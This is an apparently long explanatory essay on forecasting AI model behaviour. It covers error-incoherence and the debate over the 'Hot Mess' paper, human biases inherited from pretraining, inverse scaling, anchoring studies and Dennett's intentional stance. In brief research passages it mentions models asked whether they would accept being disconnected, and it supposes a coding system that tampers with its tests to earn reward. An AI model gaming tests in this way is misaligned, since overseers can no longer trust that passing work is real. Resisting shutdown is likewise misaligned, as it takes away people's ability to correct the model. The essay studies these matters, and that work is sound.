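Error-incoherence on a single test equals the model's pass rate on that test. Over a large set of equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a pass if the model had tried again.

Error-incoherence can therefore rise while a model improves. Suppose an older model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 across a set of tests. Its error-incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If its successor has a bias² and a variance of 0.05 each, error-incoherence doubles to 0.50, even though total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

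### Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which can reason at length before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers hard science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, they tried to fix reported problems in real software. They also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

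The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they showed the model ten sets of worked examples and took three attempts with each. They asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for a probability for every option, so a model could divide probability among several options rather than having to pick one. Their main measure for these questions uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of squared distances, which gave similar results.

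The researchers then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning and on SWE-bench tasks where the models took more actions. The safety results are weaker evidence that the pattern is general, because the researchers show multiple-choice results only for the question sets with a noticeable trend.

One commenter thought the main finding was trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean a higher share of random ones. If a task is far beyond a model's abilities, the model will fail every time, and its error-incoherence will be 0. In the table above, harder tests have lower error-incoherence.

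To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Another LessWrong user pointed out that this might reflect the questions rather than the models. A question might have only one answer that a short argument can support, but three that a long one can.

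Long reasoning may also be a sign that a model is struggling and will settle on an answer more or less at random. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that lets them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself scattered the answers, we would expect error-incoherence to rise. Whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency or only accompanies it, a forecaster who sees an unusually long chain of reasoning should be less confident that the model would give the same answer again.

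### Do larger models fail more randomly?

The Qwen3 models share a design but range in size up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest group and higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest group noisy.

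The larger models were more accurate on every group of questions. On hard questions, bias fell with size about as fast as it did on easy ones, but variance fell much more slowly, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. He notes that error-incoherence in Google's Gemma3 models fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. He thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. Hägele and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama3 models, whose error-incoherence on MMLU didn't rise with size on the hardest questions.

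One of the paper's authors replied that two of its three main comparisons, the survey and an experiment with small artificial models, do link intelligence to higher error-incoherence. But the survey records opinions, so it is weak evidence of how language models fail. The evidence from real models supports only the narrower claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent" in their blog post about the paper.

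Developers can reduce variance without changing the model by averaging several independent answers to the same question. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, using averages of up to 32 answers. If bias² and variance are both 0.05, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.005, which lowers total error from 0.10 to 0.055 and error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.09. Averaging doesn't help much with irreversible actions, such as sending a payment.

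Averaging a model's answers doesn't remove the mistakes it repeats, and rerunning the model won't reveal them because the answers agree. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, observe that these repeated errors often differ between language models. They improved detection by also using a second model's internal states.

### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

The experiment with artificial models was meant to show whether a system learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. Hägele and colleagues used a simple mathematical function with four variables:

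f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

We can picture this function as a bowl. Its lowest point is at b, and the matrix A determines its shape. The researchers made the bowl curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They then recorded 20,000 runs of a program that moves downhill in small steps of fixed length.

Next, they trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position. The models read and wrote positions and steps as strings of digits. They ranged in size from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. After training, each model took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

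Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence was higher. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to take many accurate steps in a row.

RobertM objects that a small model's bias comes from a lack of ability. If a model gets stuck halfway down the bowl, its final position is consistently wrong, but we have no reason to think it was aiming for a different point. A commenter defended the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it, but left open how strong that evidence is. The objection also applies to the other experiments, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry rather than an unwanted goal.

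The experiment also measures a different kind of variance from the others, one that comes from differences between starting points. At each step, the models output the digits to which they assigned the highest probability, so a model that started twice from the same point would take exactly the same path. A forecaster with a copy of the model could perfectly predict its path from any starting point, however high its error-incoherence.

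### The dispute over the word "coherence"

The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence" and claimed that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. Many readers took this to mean that the models become more confused or less able to pursue a goal. One commenter asked how anyone could believe this when AI companies were competing to build systems that stay on track through increasingly long tasks. The paper's claim is compatible with progress on long tasks, because a system can fail much less often while a larger share of its remaining failures is random.

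RobertM mainly objects that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "coherent". A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. If a powerful system has a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001, its error-incoherence is about 0.999, yet it almost always does what it set out to do. RobertM doubts that such a high score should reassure us. A co-author of the paper replied that it should, to some extent, because when such a system pursues a goal nobody trained it to pursue, that goal is unlikely to be the same across copies or over time.

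Another commenter observed that random behavior can be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. The choices vary as much as possible but still fit the ideal model, because all three options have the same expected utility against an opponent who does the same.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe language models as dynamical systems, which move from one state to the next according to some rule. They say that the systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random would have no chance of optimizing such an objective.

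The measure-zero argument would also count against systems that already exist. RobertM quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, that systems that write grammatical English have measure zero too. Developers have still built them, because training isn't a random pick. An author accepted the comparison and said it supported the argument, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that complete long tasks. The author answered that this work reduces total error, and that nobody is trying to change how much of the error is random. That may be true, but then only measurement can show how future error will split between bias and variance, and the measure-zero argument can't settle it.

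In another reply, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They distinguished this from two other things people might mean by "coherence", which are how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They have since changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper and revised the blog post.

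### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and AI companies have released much more capable systems since then. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication on newer models.

The closest later evidence is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. Accuracy improved much more than reliability. Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the task and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

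Rabanser and colleagues measure, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Success rates of 90% and 10% both score 0.64, but for a single pass/fail task they give error-incoherence of 0.90 and 0.10. The slow progress the researchers report therefore shows that newer agents are still hard to predict from one run to the next, but not that a growing share of their errors is random.

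Some variation between runs may come from ambiguous instructions rather than inconsistency in the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) identifies such ambiguity as one of three sources of unreliability in agents that operate a computer as a person would, along with randomness during execution and variation in the agent's behavior. An agent asked to "clean up" a folder might delete old files on one run and sort them on the next. An expected-utility model could predict either action if the forecaster knew how the agent had interpreted the request.

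### Using error-incoherence in a forecast

Error-incoherence doesn't measure coherence in the decision theorist's sense. A system with circular preferences could make the same choices on every attempt, and one with consistent preferences could score close to 1 because it makes random slips in arithmetic. Finding that errors are mostly random therefore doesn't show that a system violates the axioms.

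A forecaster can use the measure to judge whether a failure is likely to happen again. In the earlier example, a forecaster who assumes that both models want to pass every test is right 60% of the time about the older model and 90% about its successor. A second forecaster assumes that a model that fails a test wanted to fail, and predicts that it will fail the same test again. He is right 75% of the time about the older model but only 50% about the successor. The idealized rationality model has become better at predicting success but worse at explaining failure as the pursuit of some other goal.

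Hägele and colleagues' results are also partly consistent with the efficiency view. If a system's errors are pure variance, it is epistemically efficient relative to someone who sees only one answer, because that person can't tell which way the answer is off. If bias does shrink faster than variance, larger models are moving toward this kind of efficiency. But someone who can rerun the system 30 times can expect an estimate well above the average of the others to be too high.

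Failures are also less likely to be random if developers train a system toward the wrong objective. Suppose a company rewards a coding system whenever its programs pass a set of tests, and the system learns to tamper with the tests. It may do this on every run, because the reward encourages it. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their experiments don't show how common it is. They worry that when the training objective is badly specified, this consistent error will dominate as models become more capable and their other errors disappear. An expected-utility model could then predict the failures well if the forecaster used the objective the company rewarded instead of the one it intended.

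## Human biases learned from human text, and whether they fade with scale

The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting human text, including people's systematic mistakes. A model may therefore make some errors because it predicts human text well. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues suggest in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that, for many tasks, predicting text actively trains models to behave in undesirable ways.

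If this view is right, language models that predict text better may also imitate human biases more closely. What a person would write would then be a better guide to a model's answer than what is optimal, and forecasts based on ideal rationality might get worse as language models grow.

### When a common mistake is the likeliest next word

A text might begin, "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs". Many people first answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05.

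Suppose 70% of the texts with this beginning continue with "10 cents" and 30% with "5 cents". The model's loss on each text is its log score with the sign reversed, so its average loss is

Loss = −0.7 × ln(P("10 cents")) − 0.3 × ln(P("5 cents"))

| Model's forecast | "10 cents" | "5 cents" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea which | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Matches the texts | 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
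| Confident in the correct answer | 5% | 95% | 2.11 |

If 70% of the training texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, training lowers the loss by pushing the model towards assigning that answer a 70% probability, and away from always predicting the correct one. If the model then always outputs the likeliest continuation, it will be wrong every time, although only 70% of the texts were.

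A stronger predictor can also use clues about who is writing. Suppose a quarter of these texts are math textbooks, which give the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest are casual writing, which gives it 10% of the time. Overall, 30% of the texts are still right. A model that can tell the two kinds apart can cut its average loss from 0.61 to 0.33 by predicting each separately. It gives the correct answer a 90% chance in a textbook and a 10% chance in casual writing, so better prediction has made it more accurate in textbooks but more biased in casual writing.

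The training signal depends on how often a mistake appears in text, which may differ from how often people make it. The bat-and-ball puzzle is so famous that many texts explain the trap, so the most likely continuation may be the correct answer, "5 cents". Mistakes that nobody notices are less likely to appear with a correction. For example, few people write that they set a budget too high because someone had just mentioned a large number.

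### Right answers that look unlikely

Text prediction can also cause errors that people don't make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we should understand a language model through the problem it was trained to solve. They predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even on tasks with only one correct answer.

One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it wasn't.

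GPT-4 also had trouble with rare tasks. It correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Bayes' rule helps explain the cipher results:

P(answer given message) ∝ P(message given answer) × P(answer)

If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and how common the answer was in text wouldn't matter. But suppose the model decodes imperfectly, so that by its estimate the coded message fits the right answer only 10 times better than a certain wrong one. If the wrong answer is 50 times more common in text, the model will give it 5 times the probability of the right one.

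McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4 should behave as if it carried out this calculation. This is as-if rationality, but for the goal of predicting text. GPT-4's errors will surprise someone who models it as a flawless decoder, but someone who treats it as a Bayesian text predictor with imperfect knowledge of ciphers could have foreseen which messages it would get wrong.

A person who can shift letters back 13 places can also shift them back 12, and wouldn't find it harder just because few people use that cipher. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29, and 30 is the more common number in text. So asking what a person would write is useful only if it means asking what text is likely in that context, not how a person would do the task.

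### What training on correct answers changes

After pretraining, the text-prediction stage, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. They often also reward answers that a checker marks as correct. If only "5 cents" earns a reward, this training will push its probability towards 1, no matter how many people wrote "10 cents". Training also reinforces the steps that led to the answer, such as writing x + (x + 1) = 1.10, which help with similar puzzles.

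OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason this way. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version, o1-preview, some of the tasks that had troubled GPT-4. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of the easier tasks, scoring, for example, 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters.

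The preference for likely text remained, though. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. That 45-point gap is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap, even though o1-preview was far more accurate at both ends. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also tended to reason longer when the correct answer was unlikely text.

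Rewards for correct answers are less useful against biases that don't show up in any single answer. Anchoring, for example, tends to pull estimates towards a number that someone has just mentioned. Suppose a model recommends spending 50% of a budget on a project, but recommends 65% if the prompt first asks whether to spend more than 74%. Either recommendation might be sensible, so a grader has no reason to mark one down without comparing it to the other. Graders may also share the bias and prefer the biased answer.

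Studies have found that fine-tuning can either reduce biases or add them. According to Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. But other researchers found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions could give it new biases.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

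In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether these biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds per combination. Biases should be similar among models that share a dataset if they come from the instruction data, and among models that share a pretrained base if they come from pretraining.

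The researchers measured 32 biases by giving each model pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with something added to trigger the bias, and comparing its answers. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction people's answers typically do, and a negative score means it shifted the opposite way.

Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues calculated how far apart the lists were.

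| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random labels | 1.25 | 1.27 |

A model's biases depend more on its pretrained base than on its instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. But the effect is modest, since the biases of models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than those of models with the same base.

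Some of these biases hardly appeared until fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo versions still scored negative and most T5 versions still scored positive, so the base model largely determined the direction of the bias.

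This is weaker evidence for the imitation view than the paper's title suggests. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from, and nobody varied the text alone because pretraining is expensive. The experiment shows that biases depend on the base model, but not that the base model copied them from people. OLMo's negative score is hard to explain as copying. The fine-tuning was also light, with about 350,000 examples and a method that adjusts relatively few parameters, so heavier training on correct answers might change a model's biases more.

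### Errors that grew with model size

The first evidence on scaling trends seemed to support the imitation view. Stephanie Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on popular misconceptions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case where models with more parameters gave more false answers. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance gets worse as models get larger or train for longer.

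McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and tested them on models whose training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. They proposed four causes based on the 11 winning tasks.

| Cause | Example | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the prompt | Told to repeat a sentence that contains the typo "prios", the model writes "priors" | 4 |
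| The model imitates errors in its training text | Given "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass isn't wet", the model fails to conclude that it didn't rain | 1 |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Someone adds "not" to a question, and the model answers the original | 4 |
| Correct examples are misleading | After examples in which every good bet won, the model calls a good bet bad because it lost | 2 |

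Only one of the 11 tasks fits the explanation that models copy human mistakes. Paid contractors, who could look things up, agreed with the correct answers at least 98% of the time on every task, including the one about wet grass. So most of these errors came from training on human text but weren't errors that careful people make.

In the betting task, models judge whether a bet was worth taking given its expected value, regardless of the outcome. Larger models were worse at following the ideal model's rule on this task.

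Many of these trends reversed at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks. On six others, including those about bets and wet grass, it fell at first and then rose, and on the remaining task it rose throughout.

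Wei and colleagues suggest that small models guess because they can't do either the real task or an easier one that resembles it. Medium-sized models learn the easier task and do worse than guessing, while large models can ignore the easier task. For example, if someone adds "not" to a set of yes-or-no questions, a model that can't understand the questions will guess and get about half right. A model that understands everything except "not" could get nearly all of them wrong.

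The error can persist even when performance improves with scale. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. But when the prompt included one solved example with its reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored nearly 100% on the wet-grass task.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, in tests of open models with up to 405 billion parameters. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Small models will beat large ones on some problems in any large benchmark by chance, so whether new models fail on the same problems is more informative than how many such problems there are.

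Anyone extrapolating from the contest's models would have expected a larger model to do worse on all 11 tasks, and would have been wrong about seven.

### Errors that grow with longer reasoning

Developers now also improve models by letting them reason for longer, which can cause errors that a quick answer would have avoided. Gema and colleagues told models something like "you have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were, with the correct answer always being 2.

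Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the researchers ranked DeepSeek R1's five attempts at each question by length, its accuracy with five distracting statements fell from 70% on the shortest attempts to 30% on the longest. But R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set its reasoning budget, so it may have reasoned longest when it was already confused. Claude's accuracy fell in both setups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

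Some of the models' mistakes came from confusing a problem with a famous one it resembled. One prompt said that in a room of n people, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there were. The models tried to apply the solution to the "birthday paradox". Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve their accuracy, probably because the paradox became harder to recognize.

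In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it some other students' grades largely fixed the problem.

Gema and colleagues found, however, that longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so it didn't bring back the older failures. Model size and reasoning length therefore seem to produce different errors, and we can infer little about one from a trend in the other.

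### Anchoring and framing in newer models

Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning reduces classic human biases. He gave 30 management decisions to seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version meant to trigger one of six biases. The scores again run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the bias runs in the same direction as in humans.

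| Bias | What it does to people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Pulls estimates towards a number they have just seen | +0.16 |
| Availability | Makes easily remembered events seem more likely | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keeps them investing in a failing plan | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | Makes them favor evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Changes their choice when the same facts appear as gains or losses | −0.34 |
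| Loss aversion | Makes losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 |

Only anchoring was clearly human-like. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.16 means the anchor moved the average answer by about 1.6 points. Framing clearly moved the models in the opposite direction from people. The loss aversion figure is much less certain because it comes from five decisions that gave very different results.

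Reversed biases are a problem for forecasts based on ideal rationality and for those based on human behavior. An ideal agent would give the same answer to both versions of a decision and score 0, so a model that scores −0.34 on framing is as far from the ideal as one that scores +0.34. A forecast based on human behavior would get the direction of the −0.34 model's bias wrong. Kraishan hypothesizes that developers may have trained models so hard to sound rational that they overcorrect.

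Reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that answered directly, and bias didn't reliably shrink as a model reasoned more. The evidence on the amount of reasoning covers a narrow range, since Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 tokens (words or pieces of words) even when it was allowed 8,192. Asking models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five decisions that tested for it, but only by 0.015 on average.

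The direction of a bias can also depend on the task. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested three biases in models that were looking for security flaws in software. Framing had the largest effect, and describing the code in terms of gains made the models detect fewer flaws. Six models moved towards a verdict suggested in the prompt, but a GPT model moved away from it.

Moving towards a suggested number isn't always irrational. If someone asks whether you plan to spend more than 74% of a budget, you might reasonably infer that 74% is a normal amount. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, dealt with this by telling models that some anchors came from a random-number generator. The models had to estimate factual quantities, with one anchor 1.5 times the true value and the other the true value divided by 1.5. He measured anchoring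 as

Index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the model's estimates, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored about 0.95 with random anchors, so its estimate was typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, so its estimate was only about 3% higher after the high anchor. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also scored low.

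This doesn't show that the newer models are immune to anchoring. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, and a model that can do that doesn't need an anchor. The management decisions in Kraishan's study had no correct answer. Anchoring may therefore fade on factual questions as models learn more facts, but persist on questions of judgment. Earlier studies that Jhang reviews also conflict. One found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor.

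Other biases have nearly disappeared in the newest models, at least on clearly stated problems. In one of Jhang's tests, a condition affects 1%, 10% or 30% of people, and a diagnostic test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of having the condition is 8%, 50% or 79%, respectively. Someone who ignores how common the condition is might answer 90% every time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the correct answers. When a small pilot study presented similar problems as stories, the much older GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average.

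People who learn how something turned out also tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Jhang told models an outcome, then asked them to ignore it and estimate its probability from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't been told it. He warns that the wording of the question might explain the difference.

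### Which biases faded, persisted or grew

The studies used different tasks and scores, so the table compares the direction of their results rather than the size. The table includes the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of thinking two claims are more likely to both be true than one of them is on its own. GPT-3 made this mistake in early tests.

| Trend | Error | Model and date of study | Result | Source |
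|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded | Ignoring how common a condition is | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | Answers rose with the base rate at almost exactly the correct rate | Jhang |
| Faded | Conjunction fallacy | GPT-5, 2026 | 18.8% of judgments, against 58.5% for people | A study cited by Jhang |
| Faded | Failing on rare versions of easy tasks | o1-preview, 2024 | 99.9% on the rare acronym task, 100% on the common one | McCoy and colleagues |
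| Persisted | Preferring likely text | o1-preview, 2024 | 45-point gap on the cipher, against 38 for GPT-4 in 2023 | McCoy and colleagues |
| Persisted | Anchoring on questions of judgment | Seven models, 2026 | +0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1 | Kraishan |
| Grew with model size | Continuing a pattern after an instruction to break it | PaLM, up to 540 billion parameters, 2022 | One of 4 tasks out of 11 that still got worse | Wei and colleagues |
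| Grew with reasoning length | Being distracted by irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Gema and colleagues |

Most of the errors that faded were on questions with a correct answer that developers can check. Anchoring persists on questions of judgment, which have no such answer. This fits the idea that training mainly removes mistakes that someone can score. The distraction errors are an exception, because they persist even though anyone can check that an apple and an orange make two fruits. Developers may not have trained models on such strange questions.

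### When to ask what a person would write

Suppose a prompt moves a model's answer by s, and a forecast based on the bias in people's answers predicts that it will move by h. The idealized rationality model predicts no movement, so its error is |s|, while the human-based forecast has an error of |s − h|. If s is positive, the human-based forecast is better exactly when h is between 0 and 2s.

The average anchoring score was 0.16, so predicting a human-like shift would have been more accurate than predicting no shift, as long as the predicted shift was smaller than 0.32. The framing score was −0.34, so predicting any shift in the human direction would have been less accurate than assuming the model was rational.

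To predict a model's answer, asking what a person would write is most useful when a mistake is common in text, people rarely correct it, and developers can't easily score the answer. Asking what is optimal works better for clearly stated problems with checkable answers. For example, we should expect a recent model to correctly calculate the chance of illness from a test result. But if we ask it how much of a budget to spend and happen to mention 74%, we should expect a higher answer than if we had mentioned 20%. Running the model with both numbers would give a better forecast than asking either question.

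## Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals: Dennett's intentional stance

We can predict a model's answer by asking which answer is best, or by asking how training shaped the model. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes both strategies, along with a third, using a chess-playing computer as its example.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's next move from the laws of physics and the state of its parts. This would work in principle, but there are far too many parts to track. In practice, the physical stance is mostly useful for predicting breakdowns, such as that the computer won't respond if it isn't plugged in.

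An opponent who takes the design stance predicts the computer's move by working through the program's instructions, assuming the computer will carry them out. An opponent who takes the intentional stance ascribes goals and information to the computer and predicts that it will make the best move given both. The intentional stance requires the least knowledge of the computer but the strongest assumptions. If the program has a weakness, the prediction can fail even though the computer is working as designed.

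Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to predict the computer's move by looking for the best one. He still called such predictions precarious, because the position might have no single best move or the opponent might not be good enough to find it.

We take the intentional stance towards animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese. We ascribe to it a belief about where the cat is and a desire to avoid cats, and we assume that it uses the belief to act on the desire. Without that assumption, we couldn't use the belief and desire to predict where it will go. This is why Dennett thinks we can't use beliefs to predict behavior without assuming some rationality.

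In 1971, Dennett didn't claim that the computer really had beliefs. An opponent will make the same forecast whether she says it has "beliefs" or "stored information". In a later essay, "True Believers", he claimed that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way across a wide range of behavior. Like Friedman with his billiard player, he doesn't require the system's internal workings to match the forecaster's reasoning.

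In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that beliefs and desires capture patterns that persist despite physical disturbances. For example, a woman who has promised to meet a friend at noon might drive, or take the train if the road is closed. Someone using only physics would have to calculate a different path in each case, but her friend can predict that she will be there.

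### What to do when a forecast fails

Dennett says that when people do something unexpected, we first question our assumptions about what they knew or wanted. For example, they may not have heard a question we assumed they had heard. If our forecasts keep failing, we may start to list exceptions to rationality. A creature that knows B is true if A is true, and learns that A is true, might conclude B when the subject is food but not when it is weather. Each exception makes forecasting more cumbersome. With enough of them, we are describing how the creature works instead of assuming it is rational, which is the design stance.

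The same thing happens with GPT-4's arithmetic, which was right for the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula but wrong for a rarer variant. GPT-4's training explains why the rarer formula caused the trouble. A forecaster who assumed rationality might suspect that GPT-4 had misread the second question or didn't want to get it right, but neither idea explains why it failed on the rarer formula.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that we often predict and explain people's mistakes without giving up talk of beliefs. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

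An ideally rational person would also believe everything that follows from their other beliefs. Stich imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, whose data implied that an operation at his factory was dangerous. The operation caused an explosion, and nobody could have worked out the danger from the data until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. The ideal model predicts that Oscar would have stopped the operation.

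Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. One, the "hard line", is that we can't coherently describe someone's beliefs when they contradict each other, so the forecaster has to use another stance. On this view such cases should be rare, because natural selection favors creatures with true beliefs. Stich answers that natural selection favors useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that gets sick from one food and then avoids every similar food may live longer, even though it is wrong about most of those foods.

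The "soft line" is to start with an ideal agent, weaken its memory or reasoning in specific ways, and see which version best predicts a real agent. Dennett had doubts about this approach and compared a theory that permits a fixed amount of irrationality to a rule of chess that permits a fixed number of illegal moves. He later accepted that we learn generalizations about people's errors, but insisted that we add them to a framework that assumes rationality.

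The soft line is more useful for forecasting. In one of Dennett's examples, you predict that a chess player will forget about your knight once you move your queen. You expect that specific lapse, but to predict his next move you also need to assume that he is trying to win and understands the rest of the position.

Stich would drop the ideal of rationality and compare other people with ourselves. We imagine being in their place, with our own weaknesses, and ask what we would believe. This makes familiar mistakes easy to understand and strange ones hard. Stich gives the example of Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. If Otto said that he saw the light and remembered the plan, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation, we wouldn't believe him.

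An AI system might become much more capable and still make mistakes like Otto's. Dennett's approach lets a forecaster assume the system is generally rational and use the design stance to predict those mistakes. Stich's approach works well for errors people share, such as anchoring, but helps little with errors we can't imagine making. If training removes the familiar errors first, comparing a system with ourselves will become less useful as the system improves.

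### Is it an agent or a device?

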